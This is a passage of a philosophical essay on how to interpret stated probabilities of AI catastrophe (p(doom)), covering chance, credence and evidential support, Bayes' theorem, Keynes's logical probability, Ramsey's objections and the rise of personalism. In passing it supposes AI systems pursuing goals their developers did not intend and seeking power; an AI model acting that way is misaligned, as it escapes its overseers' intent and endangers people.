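# Logical and Evidential Probability and the Risk of AI Catastrophe

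## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe could mean

Researchers, company heads and forecasters now publicly state probabilities of AI catastrophe, and their numbers differ widely. Such a number is called p(doom), a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent catastrophe. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, the term began as an in-joke in online rationalist circles in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023. Someone who says "The probability of AI catastrophe is 20%" could mean a physical chance, a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks. She could mean her credence, which is her own degree of confidence. Or she could mean that the evidence supports the prediction of catastrophe to degree 0.2, whether or not anyone has that much confidence in it. Logical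 and evidential theories of probability concern this third meaning. John Maynard Keynes set one out in 1921, and Rudolf Carnap, Henry Kyburg, Ray Solomonoff and Timothy Williamson later built very different ones.

People who state a probability of AI catastrophe mean different things by "catastrophe". Some count only extinction and others include dystopias, as AISafety.info notes in *What is "p(doom)"?*; some count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some leave out deliberate misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring down civilisation, requires anyone who gives such a probability to define the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the figure. The event, setting and period determine which claim the probability is about. The evidence is part of what the probability means if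 it is a degree of support, but only a means of finding it out if it is a physical chance.

### Chance, credence and support

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an everyday example of each reading. The claim that a particular radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years is about physics. Someone who says she isn't sure it will rain in Canberra this week, but that it probably will, is expressing her own confidence. The claim that, in light of the seismological and geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade is about what those data support.

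Physical probabilities are easiest to work with when there are frequencies to count, and there are none for AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objects to inductive estimates because they lack a reference class, a set of similar cases whose frequency could give a probability to the single case. Frequencies also work badly for one-off events. A fair coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1. Some theorists allow physical chances for single events, so a stated probability of AI catastrophe could coherently refer to such a chance, but it is hard to find anyone who claims to have measured it.

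It is easy to confuse an unknown chance with a middling one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher. Someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. If asked for the probability that it will land heads, they could give a good answer about the available evidence, "one half", or a good answer about the coin, "either 0 or 1, but I don't know which". If they then glimpse a head on one side, the probability relative to their evidence rises from 1/2 to 1, while the physical probability stays the same. The first atomic bomb test is a similar real case. Before the test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, so the physical chance was zero, but given what people knew beforehand, there was a risk to worry about.

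Many cases mix ignorance with chance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the research centre CSET at Georgetown University, describes a die whose roller has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The physical chance of rolling a star is then 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on the three unseen faces. The difficulty of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend may be already fixed but unknown, like the hidden faces. What governments would do in a crisis may be more a matter of chance, like the roll. A single figure of 20% combines both kinds of uncertainty without showing how much comes from each.

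Writers on AI risk mostly say that they mean credence. On AISafety.info's account, a person with a p(doom) of 20% is like someone who thinks a team 20% likely to win and might bet against it at 4 to 1. She is not reporting how often doom has happened in some set of cases, or the result of a formal model. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise define P(doom) as a subjective probability and add that there is no standard method for calculating it. Philosophers have long measured a credence by the price a person would pay for a bet, but this method fits AI catastrophe awkwardly because someone who bet on it might not survive to collect. A man in Britain placed a bet with the same problem during the solar eclipse of August 1999, when he stood to win a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask which odds a person regards as fair, whether or not she would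 place the bet.

Others use a stricter notion of probability. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence that "an ideally reasonable observer should assign" on currently available evidence. This is the confidence the evidence would justify, whether or not anyone actually has it. For example, if a traveller cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for her decision, even if it is empty. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses the same kind of probability to define existential catastrophe itself. She suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that it is best understood in terms of a loss of expected value, calculated with one's evidential probabilities. She also considers it reasonable to define it by the value actually lost,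 but that definition risks false positives. Helping a stranger across the road might, through unforeseeable effects, lead to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later, and it would be a little odd to call the help itself an existential catastrophe.

These two meanings are easy to confuse. *Not Even Wrong* recognises only two influential interpretations of probability, subjective and objective, where "objective" means frequencies, and it classes every p(doom) as subjective. But it then describes subjective probability as a degree of *rational* belief given the available evidence. A person can be 50% confident of something even when her evidence does not make that confidence rational. Evidential theories are about this difference between the confidence a person has and the confidence her evidence makes rational, but the essay's two categories leave no separate place for it.

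### P(H | E) and Bayes' theorem

The standard notation for a probability in the light of evidence is P(H | E), which one reads as "the probability of H given E". H is the hypothesis, here that AI will cause a catastrophe of some specified kind, and E is a body of evidence. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

Bayes' theorem follows from it in one step:

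P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after considering E.

For comparing hypotheses there is a handier version. Write the theorem once for H and once for not-H, and divide the first by the second. P(E) cancels, and what remains is the odds form:

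P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

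An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both versions. A factory has three engines that make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% respectively are faulty. An inspector picks up a faulty item and wants to know the probability that the third engine made it. That engine makes half of all items, so the prior is 0.5, and the likelihood is 0.04. The factory makes 200 faulty items out of 6,000, so P(E) is about 0.033. The posterior is 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.033, or 0.6. In odds form, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The other two engines together make 80 faulty items out of 3,000, about 2.7%, so the likelihood ratio is 4 to 2.7, or 1.5. The posterior odds are therefore 3 to 2, which is also 60%.

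The priors here come from production figures, which nobody would dispute, but there are no such figures for AI catastrophe. Suppose one researcher starts at 2% and another at 50%, and both agree that a new finding is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first researcher's odds rise from 1:49 to 3:49, or just under 6%. The second's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Although they agree on the strength of the new evidence, the second researcher's odds are still 49 times the first's. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts Bayes' theorem, but they disagree about where a prior may come from, especially the initial prior, which applies before any evidence.

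### One claim, several bodies of evidence

A crime investigation shows how a probability can depend on evidence without depending on opinion. Suppose someone with a key has emptied an office safe. Ten people hold keys, and the detective knows nothing that sets one of them apart, so on her evidence the probability that the bookkeeper did it is 1/10. Then a camera recording clearly shows that the thief is left-handed. Three of the ten are left-handed, including the bookkeeper, so the probability rises to 1/3. Later, the airline confirms that the bookkeeper was on another continent that night, and the probability drops almost to zero.

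These figures are consistent with each other, just as a town can be ten miles from one city and ninety from another. P(H | keys) = 1/10 is still true after the airline has called, but the detective now has different evidence, so she should use a different figure. She wasn't wrong on the first day, even though the bookkeeper was innocent all along, because the evidence she had then supported a probability of 1/10.

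Now suppose that everyone in the office dislikes the bookkeeper and is therefore certain that he did it. Their credences are close to 1, but the probability of his guilt on the evidence is close to 0. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson writes that present evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even though everyone is irrationally certain of it. He also distinguishes evidential support from physical chance, since a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence even though its chance of being true is 1.

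This affects how one reads opinion surveys. A much-cited 2023 survey asked AI researchers "What probability do you put on" future AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, a wording that invites a credence. The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band for a similar question put to an audience at Harvard. Both results describe what people think. The opinions of well-informed people are some evidence about the risk, but it takes a further argument to get from the median answer to what the evidence as a whole supports.

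### Two people, 2% and 50%

Personalism is the view that probabilities are credences and that rationality requires only two things of them. They must obey the axioms of probability, and when someone becomes certain of E, and of nothing stronger, her new credence in H must equal her previous P(H | E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this austere version with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Most of the field accepted it in the mid-twentieth century, partly because of arguments about betting.

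A personalist can fault a forecaster who gives 20% to extinction from AI this century but 15% to extinction from any cause in the same period, because the second event includes the first. A personalist can also fault a forecaster who says that a certain test result would double her p(doom), learns that result and nothing else, and doesn't change her figure. Personalists have few other grounds for objecting to a probability. Someone could be certain that this very sentence rules the universe without breaking either rule. Some personalists also require regularity, which means giving anything possible a probability above zero. That would rule out a p(doom) of exactly 0%, but it would still allow a probability of 0.999 for the claim about the sentence.

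If one researcher puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 50%, a personalist holds that neither has made a mistake, provided each is coherent and has updated properly. Their statements do not strictly contradict each other, since each reports her own confidence. Exchanging evidence may bring them closer, but if they share all their evidence and still differ, the personalist would still not fault either.

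*Evidence-relative probability* is a general term for any view on which a probability measures how strongly evidence E supports hypothesis H. On any such view, a person's credences can be perfectly coherent and still be mistaken because they do not match the support. Someone who is certain of either doom or safety on weak evidence makes this mistake. If the evidence supports a 50% probability of catastrophe, a credence of 2% is wrong even if AI later turns out well.

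Someone who thinks this way asks what evidence each of the two researchers has. If one works at an AI company and has seen test results that the other has not, 2% and 50% could both be correct, like the detective's figures on different days. If they have the same evidence, and it supports H to only one degree, at least one of them is wrong, and possibly both.

*Not Even Wrong* uses an analogy that is in tension with its own account of probability. The essay objects that a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% are both internally coherent, so there is no principled way to decide between them. It also describes cardiologists with the same scans, patient history and training, some of whom put the probability of heart failure at 0.1% and others at 99%, and suggests that something is wrong with at least some of these doctors. Most people will agree, but coherence alone does not justify that verdict. It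 depends on the assumption that the scans support some answers much better than others. A personalist could reply that doctors with the same training start from similar priors, so a gap this wide is a sign of faulty updating. The analogy is also limited, because cardiologists have the records of many earlier patients and there are no earlier cases of AI catastrophe.

### What an evidential theory has to settle

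A p(doom) is relative to a body of evidence, and which one is not clear from the figure alone. It could be everything the speaker knows, everything that is public, or the considerations set out in one particular report. These can yield different probabilities for the same event, all of them correct. A reader who does not know which evidence a figure is based on cannot check it or compare it with another.

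Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. Permissivists deny this, but they need not accept every probability as reasonable. A body of evidence might rule out both 0.01% and 99% as the probability of AI catastrophe while leaving 5% and 15% equally reasonable.

If a p(doom) is a claim about how strongly the evidence supports catastrophe, rather than a personal opinion, it could be right or wrong before the outcome is known, and two people could argue about whether it is correct. But that helps only if there is some way to tell, at least roughly, how much support the evidence gives. Williamson holds that philosophers should resist demands for an operational definition of probability on evidence and go ahead with a "vague but powerful notion". A sceptic will answer that, without such a definition, "the evidence supports 20%" is only a more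 assertive way of saying "I am 20% confident".

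## Keynes's logical probability and Ramsey's objections, 1921 to 1931

The economist John Maynard Keynes developed his theory of probability at Cambridge, mostly between 1904 and 1907, but did not publish it until 1921, partly because of the First World War. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), in his review *J. M. Keynes, A Treatise on Probability*, recalled going over the proofs with Keynes and Bertrand Russell in 1914, when Keynes had to leave to advise the authorities in London on the financial crisis. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, credits Keynes's book with the first systematic theory of logical probability, meaning probability that is relative to evidence and determined by logic alone.

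### Support as a logical relation

In a valid argument, the premises guarantee the conclusion. Most arguments that people rely on are weaker, but Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, held that logic covers these too. In his view, the premises h of such an argument support its conclusion a to some degree, and this degree, like validity, does not depend on what anyone thinks. Keynes wrote it as a/h, which modern authors write as P(a | h).

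Keynes holds that a proposition has a probability only relative to premises. He says it is as useless to call b "probable" as to call b "equal" or "greater than". People who talk this way are leaving their premises unstated, so a p(doom) is incomplete without a statement of the evidence it is relative to.

Keynes distinguishes primary propositions, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe", from secondary propositions, such as "evidence h gives that claim a probability of 1/5". Someone who knows h and the secondary proposition can rationally be 1/5 confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, even if it never does. Keynes thinks she can know the secondary proposition by directly perceiving the relation between the evidence and the claim, in the way people perceive that a conclusion follows in a single step of a proof. He cannot define this relation in simpler terms and doubts that anyone can.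 He accepts that some people may perceive more of these relations than others.

### Probabilities that are not numbers

Keynes thought that only a limited class of probabilities have numerical values. An obvious objection is that underwriters at Lloyd's would put a figure on almost anything. Keynes replied that an underwriter only needs a premium that exceeds the risk, so we can infer at most that the probability is below some number. In August 1912, underwriters quoted premiums of 60% of the sum insured against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidential election, 30% against Taft and 20% against Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110%, so a broker who could insure equal amounts against each candidate was certain of a 10% profit.

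A court case from 1911 gave Keynes a better example. A newspaper ran a beauty contest with 6,000 entries. Readers would vote for 50 finalists, and Seymour Hicks would then pick 12 winners. One finalist did not get a fair opportunity to attend her appointment with him, and she sued for the value of her lost chance. An appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four, since there were 12 prizes for 50 women. Keynes pointed out that this ignored relevant evidence. The woman had come top in her district, which improved her chances by some unknown amount, and much depended on Hicks's personal taste. Relative to everything the court knew, her chance had no precise number, and the judge could calculate one only by leaving out some of the evidence.

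Keynes thinks some probabilities cannot even be ranked. He imagines three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set is the largest, the second varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation of wider scope. He says the question of which generalisation is most probable has no answer, and that they are not equally probable either. He pictures probabilities as points on different paths from impossibility to certainty. Two probabilities can be compared only if they lie on the same path, and all numerical probabilities lie on a single path. If one argument has all the evidence of another for the same conclusion, plus a favourable fact, we can usually say that it makes the conclusion more probable.

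A Keynesian could therefore refuse to give a p(doom) and still compare the probability of AI catastrophe with other probabilities. Keynes describes how people judge an argument that has no numerical probability by imagining two similar arguments that do, and placing the real one between them. The Keynesian might hold that the probability of AI catastrophe on present evidence is between 1/1,000 and 1/2, and deny that any exact figure exists. She could also say that a particular test result makes catastrophe more probable, without being able to say by how much.

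### Equal alternatives and the cube factory

Numerical probabilities, where they exist, come from dividing the possibilities into equally probable alternatives. The traditional rule for this is the principle of indifference, which says that alternatives are equally probable if the evidence gives no reason to favour one over another. Keynes gave the principle its name and showed that it leads to contradictions. If I know nothing about the colour of a book, "the book is red" and "the book is not red" each get a probability of 1/2. But so do "the book is black" and "the book is blue", and three mutually exclusive claims cannot all have a probability of 1/2. Someone who argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 50% because it will either happen or not makes the same mistake.

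Keynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that the alternatives have the same logical form, that none of them divide into further alternatives of that form, and that the evidence bear on each in the same way. Broad explains that "red" and "not red" don't meet these conditions because "not red" isn't a colour. "Great Britain" and "France", as places where a man might live, don't meet them either, because Great Britain divides into England, Scotland and Wales. The six faces of a die meet all three conditions. The argument for a 50% p(doom) fails under these conditions because "no catastrophe" covers many different futures.

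Indifference is harder to apply to quantities that vary continuously. The best-known example is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, from 1989. We know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. If we are indifferent between equal ranges of length, it is 1/2. But a cube with half-metre sides has faces of 1/4 of a square metre, out of a possible 1, so indifference between equal ranges of area gives 1/4. Its volume is 1/8 of a cubic metre, so indifference between equal ranges of volume gives 1/8. The probability therefore depends on whether we describe the same cubes by length, area or volume. Keynes knew the problem from the work of Johannes von Kries, whose example was the density and specific volume of a substance.

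Keynes's restriction doesn't prevent this paradox, because he made an exception for a line cut into a fixed number of equal segments. Without the exception, the restriction would rule out ranges of lengths, since any range divides into smaller ranges. Frank Ramsey, an 18-year-old Cambridge undergraduate who had discussed the book with Keynes, saw the problem. In his review, *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922), he derived the contradiction for density and volume from Keynes's own conditions. The same argument applies to the cubes. If the length is cut into two equal segments, the area into four and the volume into eight, each division satisfies Keynes's conditions. The lowest segment in each division contains exactly the same cubes, but its probability is 1/2 for length, 1/4 for area and 1/8 for volume.

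Ramsey allowed the principle only for a finite number of basic alternatives, as with dice, coins and cards. He concluded that there is no probability at all in cases like density. Keynes's restriction removes the paradoxes about colours and countries, but it removes the cube paradox only if he drops his rule for equal segments. There would then be no numerical probability in the factory example, which would fit well enough with the rest of Keynes's theory.

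The same problem affects forecasts of AI. Suppose someone knows only that a dangerous system will take between 5 and 15 years to build. If she treats equal ranges of time as equally probable, the probability that the system will be built within 10 years is 1/2. If she instead treats equal ranges of speed as equally probable, where speed is the fraction of the work done each year, the probability is 3/4.

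Peden describes a related problem about initial priors. Someone who is neutral about each of many claims is far from neutral about whether at least one of them is true. If there are ten independent routes to AI catastrophe and we give each a probability of 1/2, the probability that at least one leads there is 1,023/1,024. If catastrophe instead requires ten independent steps and we give each a probability of 1/2, the probability of catastrophe is 1/1,024, and ignorance cannot support both figures.

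### Ramsey's objections

In his 1922 review of Keynes, Ramsey denied that a probability relation holds between every two propositions. Keynes thought there was one between any two that do not contradict themselves, for example "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general", and he explained the lack of a sensible number by saying that the probability was non-numerical. Ramsey thought it simpler to say that there was no probability, because the two claims have nothing to do with each other. He also thought that a probability could have a number that nobody is able to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* summarises the review as denying that anyone perceives Keynes's relations, but the review is milder than that. In it Ramsey still writes about "the relation which actually holds between two propositions", and he calls the ability to perceive it insight.

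By 1926 Ramsey had stopped believing in Keynes's probability relations altogether. He read part of "Truth and Probability" to a Cambridge philosophy club that year, and the essay appeared in 1931, after his death. Gerrard (2023), in *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism*, quotes Ramsey's central complaint, that "there really do not seem to be any such things" as these relations. Ramsey said that he did not perceive them. The objection is serious because Keynes did not define the relation and held that people know it directly, so he had little else to offer someone who did not perceive it.

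Ramsey suspected that other people did not perceive the relations either, because they agreed so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. Everyone accepts the general laws, such as the rule for multiplying probabilities, but hardly anyone can give particular values. He compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry while no one could tell whether a given object was round or square.

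Ramsey argued that people agree least about these relations in the simplest cases, where the relations should be easiest to see. This counts against a reply Keynes might have made, that the relations are hard to see in complicated cases. For example, nobody claims to know what probability one of the propositions "This is red" and "That is blue" gives the other. People do agree that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but no one can say exactly which evidence this probability is relative to. It would be strange if they could see clearly how that evidence relates to the coin landing heads without being able to say what the evidence is.

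Keynes could say that the probability connecting "This is red" and "That is blue" is one of his non-numerical ones. Ramsey thought a relation about which one can say so little would be of little scientific use. He also found the answer paradoxical. Suppose the evidence is that this object is round and that a billion other round objects were red. Anyone who believes in induction must give "This is red" a probability comparable with ordinary numbers. If the probability was not comparable with any number at the start, it must have become comparable at some point, perhaps after the 233rd object, and it is hard to see why the change would happen there.

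Ramsey's remaining objection concerns a passage in which Keynes makes probability relative to human powers. Keynes says the degree of belief that is rational for us does not presume perfect logical insight. Otherwise, he feared, we would be "altogether adrift in the unknown", since some logical relations may be permanently beyond us. In 1922 Ramsey compared him to a surveyor who, afraid of getting the heights of mountains wrong, declares that heights are relative to surveyors' instruments and gives a mountain hidden in mist a non-numerical height. In 1926 Ramsey added that the passage is inconsistent with most of the book, where the relation between premises and conclusion holds whether or not anyone can see it. Keynes needs this relation to be independent of human minds for probability to be objective, but people must also be able to see it if it is to guide their beliefs.

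### What Keynes gave up

Ramsey died in January 1930, aged 26, and Keynes replied the following year in a review of his collected papers. In the passage that Gerrard reproduces, Keynes accepted that the rules of probability are rules for keeping one's degrees of belief consistent. He now said that the initial priors are "part of our human outfit", perhaps a product of natural selection, and more like perception and memory than like formal logic. He wrote, "So far I yield to Ramsey—I think he is right." But he did not think that Ramsey had separated rational degrees of belief from belief in general, or that calling induction a useful mental habit fully explained it.

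If initial priors come from human nature, logic alone does not fix a/h, the probability of a given h, and Keynes's central claim of 1921 fails. But he still distinguished actual from rational confidence, as every evidential theory must.

Historians disagree about how much Keynes conceded to Ramsey. Bradley Bateman argues that he adopted Ramsey's theory that probabilities are degrees of belief, which bets can measure. Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell argue that he kept the logical theory. Jochen Runde takes a position in between, that Keynes gave up the logical relations but still believed that many probabilities have no number. The dispute persists partly because Keynes wrote little about probability after 1921, and partly because "So far I yield" follows a long summary of Ramsey's views and he does not say how much of that summary he accepts.

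Gerrard's reading is close to Runde's and seems to fit the evidence best. Keynes never mentioned Ramsey's method of measuring belief by bets, and degrees of belief can be consistent without all having numbers. Bateman argues that Keynes must have accepted measurement because he used mathematical expectation in Chapter 11 of *The General Theory*, his 1936 book on economics. Gerrard answers that the chapter never mentions mathematical expectation and mentions probability only once. Keynes did have doubts about the *Treatise* by May 1926, when he wrote to Friedrich Urban, its German translator, that much in it was unsatisfactory and that the ultimate theory might differ very considerably from his own.

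### Does disagreement show that there is no relation?

Disagreement alone is weak evidence against a logical relation. People disagree about whether long arguments are valid, but nobody infers that validity is a matter of opinion. Peden stresses that, on Keynes's view, a probability is like validity in being a feature of an argument rather than a state of mind. However, people can settle disputes about validity by breaking the argument into steps so small that everyone can see whether each one works. If probability were similar, people should agree more as the cases get simpler, but Ramsey denied that they do. Broad, who largely agreed with Keynes, admitted that there are no rules for judging which evidence is irrelevant, and that one ultimately has to rely on direct insight.

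A defender can question Ramsey's examples. Perhaps "This is red" and "That is blue" are as unconnected as the carpet and Napoleon, so there is no relation to see. People also agree about some simple cases. Patrick Maher, who defends what he calls inductive probability as an ordinary concept distinct from anyone's degree of belief, gives the example of a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. Nearly everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, and the evidence fits in one sentence, so Ramsey was wrong that the agreed cases are always complicated. But the coin has two symmetrical alternatives, which makes it one of the easy cases that Ramsey's own version of the principle of indifference covered. A personalist can also explain the agreement by saying that people have similar habits of thought.

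Later work in Keynes's tradition has not produced agreement about less symmetrical cases. Peden traces Keynes's idea through several philosophers, including Roy Harrod and Henry Kyburg, and takes the variety of their theories as a sign that the idea is robust. Frederick Benenson, for example, let only the frequencies in observed samples determine a probability. If only one object of some kind has been observed and it is red, his theory gives the next one a probability of 1 of being red, so he has to add that such a small sample should not guide belief. The variety could just as well support Ramsey, since even philosophers who believe in Keynes's logical relation differ about its values. Peden concludes that none of these philosophers clearly improved on Keynes's treatment of initial priors.

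I think the perception objection succeeds against Keynes's account of how we know these probabilities, but leaves open whether they exist. Someone who says that the evidence supports a 20% probability of AI catastrophe needs a reason other than having seen that it does. In a simple case like Ramsey's, the only premise might be that some AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Hardly anyone would claim to see what probability that premise gives to human extinction by 2100. People do offer figures relative to everything they know, but they can't list what that includes, and they don't agree on the figures as they do with the coin.

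### The same figure with different weight

In *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, Keynes also describes the weight of an argument, an idea that does not require anyone to perceive exact values. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always increases the weight, because the conclusion rests on more evidence. For example, Broad considers a man who has swallowed arsenic. On that evidence alone, he will probably be dead within half an hour. If we then learn that he has also taken an emetic, his death becomes much less probable, but the weight increases. Broad adds that a new piece of evidence may have a favourable part and an unfavourable part that cancel out, so that the probability stays the same while the weight increases.

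This can easily happen with AI catastrophe. Suppose one person has heard only that the median answer in a survey of researchers was 5%, and adopts that figure. Another has spent years studying safety tests, the conduct of AI companies and the arguments about whether advanced systems would seek power. She finds that the considerations on each side roughly balance, and also ends up at 5%. Her figure has much more weight than his. One alarming test result might reasonably move him to 15% and leave her near 5%. A published p(doom) does not tell readers how much weight it has.

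Broad complained that Keynes had not explained why anyone should prefer the weightier of two probabilities when both are correct relative to their evidence, and he suggested an answer. We assume that every event has a finite set of conditions which together make it certain to happen or certain not to. If we know only a few of them, the missing ones may well point the other way, so even a high probability is a poor reason to act as if the event will happen. If we know nearly all of them, fewer are left that could point the other way. On this reasoning, a p(doom) of 1% from someone who has looked at very little evidence should reassure us less than the same figure from someone who has looked at nearly all the relevant evidence.

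Keynes kept using the idea of weight after his exchange with Ramsey. Gerrard notes that Keynes explains "very uncertain" in *The General Theory* in terms of weight rather than probability. In a letter of 1938, Keynes linked weight to the premium people pay to hold assets they can easily sell, which they pay for comfort and confidence rather than expected return. But he thought that weights, like probabilities, are often impossible to compare. If one person has all of another's evidence and more, her argument has greater weight. But a safety researcher with access to unpublished test results and a historian who has studied how governments handled nuclear weapons each know relevant things that the other doesn't. If both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, there may be no answer to whose figure has more weight.

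## How personal probability displaced logical probability, 1931 to the 1970s

After rejecting Keynes's logical relations, Ramsey needed another account of probability. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) wrote that if asked what probability one proposition gives another, he would imagine knowing only the first and guess how confident he would then be of the second, rather than look for a relation between them. He therefore took probability to be about degrees of belief, and thought a theory of probability needed a way to measure them, because "two-thirds certain" would otherwise mean nothing. According to Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, Ramsey by then regarded a belief as a disposition to act, a view he took from Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. On that view, people's choices should reveal how strong their beliefs are.

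### Measuring belief through choices

A person's choices don't directly reveal her beliefs, because they also depend on her desires. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may doubt that it will rain, or she may not mind getting wet. Ramsey separated the two by starting with something the person doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a bicycle. If she is indifferent between "holiday if heads, bicycle if tails" and "bicycle if heads, holiday if tails", her credence in heads is 1/2. Gambles on this coin can then measure her desires. If she values a third prize exactly as much as either gamble, its value to her is midway between the values of the holiday and the bicycle.

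With that scale, or utility function u, Ramsey could measure her credence in any claim X. Suppose she is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if X is true and C if it is false. Then u(A) = P(X) × u(B) + (1 − P(X)) × u(C), and rearranging gives

P(X) = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)]

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 0 to a future in which advanced AI causes a catastrophe and 100 to a future with advanced AI and no catastrophe. Her choices among coin gambles show that she values a safe future without advanced AI at 75. If she is indifferent between banning advanced AI and going ahead, her credence that building it would cause a catastrophe is (75 − 100) / (0 − 100), or 25%. This method avoids the need for a bet that she could collect only after the end of the world. Support for a ban is therefore weak evidence of someone's p(doom), because it also depends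 on how much they value a future without advanced AI. If she valued that future at 95, the same indifference would mean a credence of only 5%.

Ramsey only sketched the mathematics, and Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem somewhat incomplete. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave a full version in 1954. He started with a person's preferences among possible acts and required them to satisfy certain axioms. One of these expresses the sure-thing principle, that someone who would prefer one act to another if she knew an event would happen, and also if she knew it wouldn't, should prefer it when she doesn't know. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability function on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an objection to inferring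 her credences from this result. Mathematical descriptions that don't use probabilities also fit her preferences, and it is unclear why the probabilistic one should describe what she really believes.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had reached a similar view independently of Ramsey. He defined a person's probability for an event more simply, as the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Both men thought physics had shown why such definitions were necessary. *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* quotes de Finetti recalling that simultaneity had once seemed perfectly clear, until people learned to ask how anyone could verify it. Ramsey compared a degree of belief to a time interval, which after Einstein had no exact meaning unless one said how to measure it.

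### Coherence and conditioning

Ramsey and de Finetti argued that credences should obey the probability axioms because someone whose credences break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to parliament passing its first AI law this year, 30% to its doing so next year, and only 40% to its doing so in one of the two years. A bettor sells her a £1 bet on this year for 20p and another on next year for 30p, and buys from her a £1 bet on either year for 40p. The payouts cancel whatever parliament does, so she loses 10p. Nobody can do this to her if her credences obey the axioms, and personalists call such credences coherent.

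She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but something would still be wrong with her credences. She values the same prospect at 50p in two parts and at 40p as a whole. Skyrms therefore reads Ramsey's cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the guaranteed loss as a symptom of this deeper inconsistency.

Pure personalists require only that a person's credences at any one time be coherent. As Angelini (2016) puts it, the choice among coherent opinions is "free and arbitrary" for a subjectivist, whereas for an objectivist only one choice can be right. When a person learns E, her new credence in H must equal her old P(H | E), an update personalists call conditioning. Conditioning on two pieces of evidence gives the same result in either order.

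In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum explains a drawback of conditioning. The person must become certain of her evidence, and no later conditioning can undo that certainty. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for uncertain evidence. His example is a man who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Beforehand his credences are 0.30 that it is green, 0.30 that it is blue and 0.40 that it is violet. Afterwards they are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so he is still not certain of any colour. Titelbaum adds that the man wants the cloth to match his couch. Violet would certainly match, green certainly would not, and blue has an even chance. Under Jeffrey's rule, he keeps these conditional credences and weights them by his new credences about the colour. His credence in a match falls from 0.55 to 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.05, or 0.175. Someone who reads an unconfirmed report of an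 alarming AI test could update her p(doom) in the same way.

### Why economists and statisticians adopted it

Personalism took more than twenty years to catch on. *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026) describes how little attention economists paid to Ramsey's essay after it appeared in 1931. Russell thought it less penetrating than Ramsey's work on mathematical logic. Harold Jeffreys, who defended a logical theory in the English tradition, wrote in 1934 that he did not understand the claim that prior probabilities are subjective. Even de Finetti seems not to have cited Ramsey until 1952.

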